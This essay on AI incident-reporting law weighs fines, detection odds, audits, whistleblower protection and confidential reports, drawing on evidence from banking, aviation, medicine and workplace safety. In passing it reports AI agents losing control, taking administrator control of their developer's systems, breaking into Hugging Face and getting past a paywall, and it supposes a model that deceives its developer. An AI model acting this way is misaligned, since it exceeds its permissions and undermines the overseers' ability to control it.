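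In the model, useful reporting happens only when the fine lies between a lower and an upper limit. Let *α* be the share of events that are truly reportable, *δ* the chance that a review classifies an event correctly, *m* the cost of the review, *c* the cost of filing a report, and *I* the chance that the government uncovers the truth about an unreported event. The lower limit is

*[(1 − α − δ + 2αδ)c + m] / (αδI)*

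Below it, reviewing events isn't worth the cost and the firm reports nothing. The upper limit is

*(α + δ − 2αδ)c / [α(1 − δ)I]*

Above it, the firm reports even the events that its review found harmless.

Suppose an AI developer's agents often behave oddly, and one odd event in ten is reportable. A review costs $5,000 and judges correctly nine times in ten whether an event is reportable. A report costs $10,000, and the state discovers half of the reportable events that go unreported. The lower limit is then about $151,000 and the upper limit $1.64 million. At California's $1 million penalty, the developer reviews each event and reports only the suspicious ones. At New York's $3 million penalty for repeat violations, it reports everything, because even an event that passed review would have a 1 in 82 chance of being reportable. The expected penalty for not reporting such an event is about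 $18,000, more than the $10,000 cost of a report.

Takáts drew two unusual conclusions. First, a regulator could charge for each report. In the example, a $10,000 fee would raise the upper limit to $3.28 million, so New York's fine would no longer flood the state with reports. Second, fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because a government that cares more about the crime investigates more, which already puts pressure on the bank. If the state in the example uncovered 90 percent of unreported cases instead of half, the upper limit would fall to about $911,000, and even California's cap would bring a flood of reports.

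He supported the model with American data. Total fines levied for neglecting to file reports by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects them, rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. The agency complained that banks were filing reports regardless of suspicion to avoid trouble. These national totals fit the theory but don't prove it, because prosecutors had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001 and the number of cases can fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of reports.

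Italian data allow a better test. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, followed 736 banks through 2012 and 2013, when supervisors inspected 325 of them. They matched inspected banks with similar uninspected ones and compared the change in reporting. Inspected banks filed about 18 percent more reports afterward, including more reports that the authorities rated high-risk. The effect came from inspections that led to action against the bank, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a fine.

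Supervisors didn't choose banks at random, so something else about the inspected banks could explain part of the rise. The study also didn't test larger fines, but it does show that supervisors can press firms harder and get more good reports as well as more bad ones. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* that bankers in Italy probably did report too many innocent transactions from 2009 to 2012, while the number of missed cases fell. They inferred the fall from their model, since unnoticed crimes can't be counted. The two studies cover different years and can both be right.

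For AI incidents, some extra reports would do little harm. A bank screens millions of transactions, but OpenAI admitted to a little over 80 losses of control in all. A state office could read 80 reports and might spot a pattern across them. Reporting also hurts a developer more than a bank, because the report concerns the developer's own conduct and not a customer's. That discourages reporting much as Takáts's reporting fee would.

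Flooding is a greater danger when companies report their users. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI faces more than 30 lawsuits over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Suppose a company expects to pay $50 million for each killing it could have prevented by warning the police. If each warning costs $50,000, the company will report any user with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone. If software cuts the cost to $500, the threshold falls to 1 in 100,000. The police would then have to find the few dangerous people among a great many harmless ones.

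### Protecting people who report in aviation and medicine

Supporters of lighter penalties often point to aviation. The US space agency NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots and airlines. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended license, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

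NASA's aviation reporting program has collected well over a million reports, but its success is weak evidence about the effect of penalties. Nobody ran a comparable program without protecting reporters from penalties, and NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs. Some pilots surely file to protect their licenses, so the protection may encourage over-reporting. Aircraft operators must still notify the government of accidents, while protected voluntary reports cover near misses. The AI laws require reports but include almost no protected voluntary reporting.

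Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital nursing units in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) and found that units where nurses rated their managers more highly recorded more medication errors. She concluded that nurses in those units were probably more willing to talk about their errors, not more careless. With only eight units, chance could explain much of the pattern, and she studied managers' behavior, not legal penalties. Still, her result is a reason not to treat a high count of reported incidents as proof of bad safety.

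In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010), Allen Kachalia and colleagues studied a program at the University of Michigan's hospitals in which staff told patients about errors and offered compensation when the hospital was at fault. New claims fell by about a third and lawsuits by about two thirds. The study compared one health system before and after the change, without control hospitals, and malpractice claims may have been falling anyway. If disclosure does cut legal costs that much, a smaller fine would be enough to make reporting worthwhile. For example, if the chance of sanction is one in three and the cost of disclosure falls from $10 million to $6 million, the fine needed falls from $20 million to $12 million.

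These programs protect individuals, mainly from their employers and licensing bodies, while the AI laws impose fines on companies. Anonymity also protects pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so removing the company's name from a report about hundreds of cooperating agents wouldn't conceal much. Protection for an AI developer would have to come from limits on how the state uses the report.

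### Whether the suit against OpenAI teaches silence

California's lawsuit of November 2026 shows why developers might want such limits. It uses OpenAI's own count of more than 80 losses of control, and the complaint cites research that OpenAI chose to publish. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in his public statement, according to Reuters. A lawyer at a rival company could reasonably conclude that it is safer to count fewer incidents and publish less about them.

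California argues that OpenAI wasn't candid. Its suit accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Reuters reports that OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. OpenAI disputes this account. The state isn't suing over the disclosures themselves, and it could have brought its claims about the Hugging Face attack without OpenAI's count of the other incidents.

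The lawsuit matters more for those other incidents, many of which nobody outside OpenAI would have discovered. The penalties for them would be small, but admitting them exposed the company to litigation, bad publicity and possible court orders, which it could probably have avoided by staying silent. OpenAI admitted, for example, that agents took administrator-level control of critical systems inside the company. An attack like that has no outside victim to complain, so the next developer to suffer one can choose whether to disclose it.

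How the case ends will affect what other companies learn from it. If Bonta settles on easier terms for incidents that OpenAI disclosed promptly than for those it held back, the case could encourage reporting. If the court or the settlement treats them alike, developers that think they are unlikely to be caught will have a reason not to report. California could also promise that in later cases it won't use a timely report as evidence against the company that filed it, while keeping the right to prove the same facts from other sources. The state would lose little when an outside victim could supply the evidence, and it would gain most from reports of incidents with no outside victim, which it might otherwise never learn about.

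### Evidence that would settle the question

No study has measured what happens to AI incident reports when a penalty rises, because no state has raised one. Each form of defensive behavior would leave different evidence.

| Suspected behavior | Where it would show up | Evidence that penalties caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking less | Audits of developers' monitoring, starting with Illinois's in 2028 | Developers monitor a smaller share of test runs after a fine goes up |
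| Narrowing what counts | Incidents that outsiders expose | More of them turn out to be events the developer had decided not to report |
| Reporting everything | Records of the state offices that receive reports | Reports increase while the number that officials find worth investigating falls |

A useful measure of the OpenAI suit's effect is the share of known incidents that the developer disclosed before outsiders found them, along with how long disclosure took. The total number of reports is less useful because it can fall either when developers hide more or when their models behave better. Researchers could compare the share and timing of disclosures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta before and after November 16, 2026. OpenAI adopted its own disclosure rules two months before the suit, so any change at the other two companies would be better evidence of the suit's effect.

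The clearest test would be for a state to change one penalty and leave the others alone. New York could, for example, triple its fine for a missed report but not its fine for breaking a safety framework. If reports of incidents without outside victims then dropped and audits showed that firms were monitoring less, the critics would have a strong case even against penalties for failing to report.

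## Larger fines or better detection

If harsher penalties might cause some incidents to be hidden, a state should look for other ways to get the same reports. It can either make punishment for failing to report more likely or make reporting less burdensome.

### What each change achieves

For the incident that costs $10 million to disclose, the fine plus concealment loss needed to deter concealment falls from $20 million to $5 million when the chance of sanction rises from one in three to two in three.

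Doubling the odds of detection deters more than doubling the fine, because a developer that is caught loses its secret as well as paying the fine. Suppose the fine is $5 million, exposure would cost the developer another $10 million, and the odds of detection are one in three. Staying silent then costs $5 million on average. Doubling the fine raises that to $6.7 million, while doubling the odds raises it to $10 million, the same as the cost of reporting.

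The table applies each change to this incident and assumes no concealment loss.

| Fine | Odds of sanction | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Does the developer report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 3 | $10 million | $3.7 million | No |
| $3 million | 1 in 3 | $10 million | $4.3 million | No |
| $20 million | 1 in 3 | $10 million | $10 million | Just |
| $1 million | 2 in 3 | $10 million | $7.3 million | No |
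| $5 million | 2 in 3 | $10 million | $10 million | Just |
| $1 million | 1 in 3 | $3.5 million (confidential report) | $3.7 million | Yes |

Better detection helps most where detection is poor. Raising the odds of detection from 10 to 11 percent cuts the required total from $90 million to $81 million, while raising them from 67 to 68 percent cuts it by only about $200,000.

Even if a company had a two-in-three chance of being penalized for concealing an incident, California's $1 million cap would secure reports only of incidents that cost up to $2 million to disclose. New York's and Illinois's $3 million cap for a repeat violation would raise that to $6 million. A two-in-three chance would be hard to reach, since coverage, discovery, pursuit and penalty would each have to be about 90 percent likely. At those odds, an incident that would cost $100 million to disclose, such as a deceptive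 model found just before a funding round, would be reported only if fines and concealment loss came to $50 million.

### The case for large fines and little policing

Becker's argument for rare but enormous fines has some force here. Suppose developers hide 12 incidents a year and an investigation costs the state $1 million. Investigating eight of them instead of four costs an extra $4 million, while raising the fine costs almost nothing. If the fine works, nobody pays it, because the developers have all reported. On this view, a legislature should set the fine at $20 million and investigate four cases instead of eight.

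One limit on fines is what a firm can pay. For the model that deceives its developer inside the laboratory, the earlier guess of a 1 in 24 chance of detection implies a fine of $230 million. Anthropic takes in that much in about 30 hours, but it is nearly half a year's sales for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue.

Larger fines also raise a problem of fairness. At those odds, one company would pay $230 million for something that 23 others had done without penalty, and that company's lawyers might have honestly misread "materially increased" catastrophic risk. American courts also have to apply the constitutional ban on excessive fines. When the California Supreme Court considered a penalty on the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds in 2005, it listed four things for courts to weigh: the defendant's culpability, the relation between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar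 laws, and the defendant's ability to pay. A nine-figure fine for hiding a near miss that hurt nobody would look disproportionate to the harm.

Judges and regulators also tend to impose fines well below the maximum, as European privacy regulators did for late breach notices. If a court normally imposed a tenth of the cap, the cap would have to be $200 million to produce a $20 million fine. Larger fines can even make a sanction less likely, if prosecutors hesitate to bring a case that could ruin a company or judges look for reasons to dismiss it. If doubling a $20 million fine made a sanction half as likely, the average cost of not reporting would fall from $10 million to $8.3 million, and the developer would stop reporting.

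### What inspections and publicity did for workplace safety

Nobody has tested whether larger fines or better detection would do more to deter AI developers, so the best evidence comes from other regulated firms, much of it from workplace safety.

David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's workplace safety agency inspected at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell 26 percent. There was no sign of lost jobs or sales. Both groups faced the same maximum fines, so the difference came from the inspections.

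Inspected employers might have recorded fewer of their injuries. The fall in costs makes that less likely, since cheap injuries are the easiest to hide. A bigger problem for the comparison with AI is that an inspector can see a missing guardrail, but the evidence of a model's deception is in logs that the developer controls.

Johnson later studied publicity on its own in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). From 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. Johnson compared what happened near workplaces fined slightly above the cutoff with what happened near those fined slightly below it, which had similar violations and fines but got no press release. After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers. He estimated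 that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement.

That is a large effect for a press release, but an AI regulator could easily publicize the wrong thing. Publicizing an incident that a developer reported on time would make reporting more damaging and so discourage it, while publicizing that a developer was caught hiding an incident would raise the concealment loss. A state that wanted the effect Johnson found would keep timely reports confidential and announce every penalty for failing to report.

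Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson, Melissa Rorie and colleagues (2016) pooled the research on deterring corporate crime in *What Works?*, a systematic review that sorted studies by type of intervention: laws, punitive sanctions, non-punitive action by agencies, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Results for single interventions were mixed, and punitive sanctions alone had no dependable effect. Combinations deterred both companies and individuals. The underlying studies varied widely in quality, and few measured whether firms reported their own offenses. They also observed fines only at the levels authorities imposed, so they can't rule out that a fine many times larger would have worked. They are evidence against expecting firms to behave differently if a legislature raises the maximum fine but leaves enforcement unchanged.

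### The measures on the table

Most of the measures that legislators have passed or proposed act on the odds of sanction, particularly on coverage and discovery.

| Measure | What it changes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's annual audits | Discovery, and the evidence for a case | Law, starting in 2028 |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Supply of auditors | Signed September 2026 |
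| Whistleblower protection | Discovery | Law in California; expert panel wants it wider |
| Confidential reports | Cost of disclosure | Law in all three states |
| OpenAI's request on models in training | Coverage | Proposal |
| November 2026 California recommendations | Coverage, discovery and possibly the cost of disclosure | Recommendations |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Coverage and discovery | Bill |
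| Federal Schatz-Warner bill | Size of the fine | Bill |

### Audits

An Illinois auditor will have to judge whether a large developer has substantially complied with the whole Act, including the duty to report incidents. According to the law firm Cooley, the developer must send the auditor's report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 30 days of receiving it, and publish a summary and a redacted version. If an auditor noticed one hidden incident in four, and a third of the rest came out anyway, the chance of discovery would rise from one in three to one in two. If discovery always led to a penalty, the total penalty needed for the $10 million incident would fall from $20 million to $10 million.

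Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in litigation. This risk makes audits useful as a deterrent. But the firm also advises companies to review the role of legal privilege in the audit, and an auditor can't find an incident that lawyers kept out of the written record.

California's legislators removed a similar duty from SB 53, a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the removal among the changes made to answer the bill's opponents. A year later, the state adopted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Despite that headline, neither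 law seems to require developers to hire auditors, since the governor's office listed mandatory third-party oversight as a new proposal two months later. Until a law makes audits compulsory, they raise the odds of detection only for developers that volunteer, and a developer with something to hide has little reason to volunteer.

Who picks the auditor may matter as much as whether there is one. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI labs, according to CalMatters, a nonprofit news outlet.

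*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors chosen and paid by the factories they audited routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked their work. Those auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

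Auditors sometimes give failing ratings to the companies that pay them. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors in 2026 for the second year in a row, according to *5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Pornhub again refused to bring in site-wide age checks. An auditor's finding does little unless the authorities follow it with a penalty.

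### Employees who speak up

Even when an incident harms no one outside the company, some employees know about it. Suppose 20 employees know, and each has a 2 percent chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does is 33 percent. If the law also protected 30 contractors and former employees who knew, and they were equally willing to talk, the chance would rise to 64 percent. That is close to the increase from one in three to two in three that cuts the required total from $20 million to $5 million, though an authority would still have to pursue the tip.

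SB 53's protections are weaker than that. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies for them, as Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) describes. An employee who suffers retaliation can win only a court order and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Recovering legal fees would do little for an engineer who lost valuable unvested shares. The expert panel that advised Governor Newsom in November recommended covering contractors and former employees.

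A state could also pay for tips. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. That model would be nearly useless for a single missed report in California, because the state's cap would limit the reward to $300,000, and a tip would earn nothing if the state also adopted the Commission's threshold.

### Cheaper reports

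Keeping reports confidential lowers the cost of disclosure. If the odds of detection are one in three, California's fine is enough to get the $10 million incident reported once a confidential report costs less than about $3.7 million. No other measure does this without a higher fine or much better detection. But the saving could be small for an incident that injured someone, since plaintiffs may still obtain the report. Confidentiality also means that customers learn less about the products they use.

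*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence on AI risks for later policy. If that is the law's purpose, the loss is tolerable, because officials still learn what happened.

### Widening what counts

Neither fines nor audits can deter developers from hiding an event that falls outside the legal definition. To address that gap, OpenAI proposed in August 2026 that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for attacks that could expose a third party's confidential data. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major laboratory to ask for changes to the law. If lawmakers also required developers to report such attacks, the chance of being penalized for hiding another Hugging Face break-in would rise from zero to a level that developers would have to consider.

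The wording is narrow, however. It wouldn't cover Claude getting past a paywall to collect public voter totals, since nothing confidential was involved. It also wouldn't cover agents that seize control of their own developer's systems, because there is no third party, and only a legal duty could bring those incidents to light.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, uses the states' four headings but drops the requirement of death or injury from two of them. Any unauthorized access to model weights or any loss of control would be a critical safety incident, so the Hugging Face break-in would easily have qualified.

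The bill also covers young laboratories with large budgets and few customers, which owe no civil penalty under the state laws. It counts a developer as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit, and federally licensed verifiers would also assess those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. State attorneys general could opt in to receive certain reports and referrals, so more prosecutors would be able to act.

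### California's November 2026 recommendations

In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report came out on November 18. Its proposals include:

- a 48-hour deadline for critical safety incidents, down from 15 days,
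- wider reporting of incidents to government agencies,
- compulsory independent testing through training, development and deployment, by auditors whom the state would license and could strike off,
- state officials, not developers, possibly assigning auditors to evaluations,
- authority for the state to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model.

Neither the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) nor CalMatters' longer list of the recommendations mentions changing the fines. If legislators adopted all of those recommendations and nothing else, the odds of sanction could rise a good deal, but the cap would stay at $1 million. The odds would then have to exceed 91 percent to deter a company from failing to report the $10 million incident.

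The shorter deadline is less effective than it seems, because a developer that can argue about when it discovered an incident can still do so under a 48-hour limit, unless the state also adopts New York's "reasonable belief" test. Rushed reports are also more likely to contain mistakes. A developer facing a $1 million fine, a one-in-four chance of being caught and a $200,000 cost of disclosure will report only if an honest but flawed report has less than a 10 percent chance of drawing the full fine. A right to correct an early report without penalty would address this risk.

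The shutdown power could either encourage or discourage reporting. Suppose a shutdown would cost a developer $100 million, and officials order one in 5 percent of the incidents they learn of, whether or not the developer reported them. Reporting the $10 million incident then costs $15 million on average, and with a one-in-three chance of detection, the fine needed to deter silence rises from $20 million to $30 million. But suppose officials never shut down a developer that reports promptly and contains the problem, and do so half the time when they find that a developer hid an incident. Even without a fine, silence then costs $20 million on average, compared with $10 million for reporting, so the developer reports. The power CalMatters describes is closer to the second design, since it would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers' lawyers could rely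 on that limit only if the statute made it explicit.

### Larger fines that legislators have considered

California came close to having both large penalties and strong detection with SB 1047, which was vetoed. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and hire an outside auditor every year, and it would have let the attorney general demand the unredacted audit report.

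The bill's heaviest penalties would have been 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for a repeat, or $20 million and $60 million for a model that cost $200 million in computing. The first-offense penalty would have been enough to cover the $10 million incident at a one-in-three chance of detection. Tying the fine to training cost also keeps Alphabet's advertising revenue from raising its fine, and it allows a large fine against a laboratory that has spent heavily but sold little. But those percentages applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a hidden near miss might have escaped them. Developers could also have disputed the cost of a training run, which depends on the price they assign to their own chips.

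Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). If that maximum applied to a missed incident report, the fine would pass $20 million after 80 days. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, it would take 360 days to reach the $90 million needed to deter. The bill would therefore be most effective against long concealment, where the state fines are weakest.

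The largest fines are in a proposed California ballot measure, which California's Legislative Analyst's Office says would allow fines of up to 20 percent of a company's California-derived revenue for certain violations. If a developer with $10 billion in revenue earned a tenth of it in California, the maximum fine would be $200 million, enough to deter hiding the $10 million incident even if the odds of being fined were as low as 1 in 21. The measure also includes penalties of up to $1 million for executives who knowingly break the rules, prison terms of two to six years for willful conduct, and a right for some private individuals and organizations to sue. Personal liability would change the decision of a manager who pays no part of the company's fine, and private suits would make enforcement more likely when an attorney general is busy or reluctant.

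### January, and the federal question

California legislators could introduce new bills from December 7, 2026. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to work quickly with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law," according to CalMatters, and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, wanted Newsom to call a special session before then (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)). Neither Becerra's statement nor Newsom's summary mentions the size of the fine.

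According to Tam's *United States*, a summary of the emerging American rules, Congress had passed none of the bills on audits or incident reporting by late November. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, has won a seat in the House and promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

A federal law could help or hurt, depending on whether it overrides state laws. Newsom asked Congress to treat California's framework as a minimum. The advocacy group ARI had already argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law lacks verification, and quoted Newsom as saying it "does a little, not enough." If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, Illinois could lose its audits, New York and Illinois could lose their $3 million fines for repeat violations, and California couldn't raise its $1 million cap.
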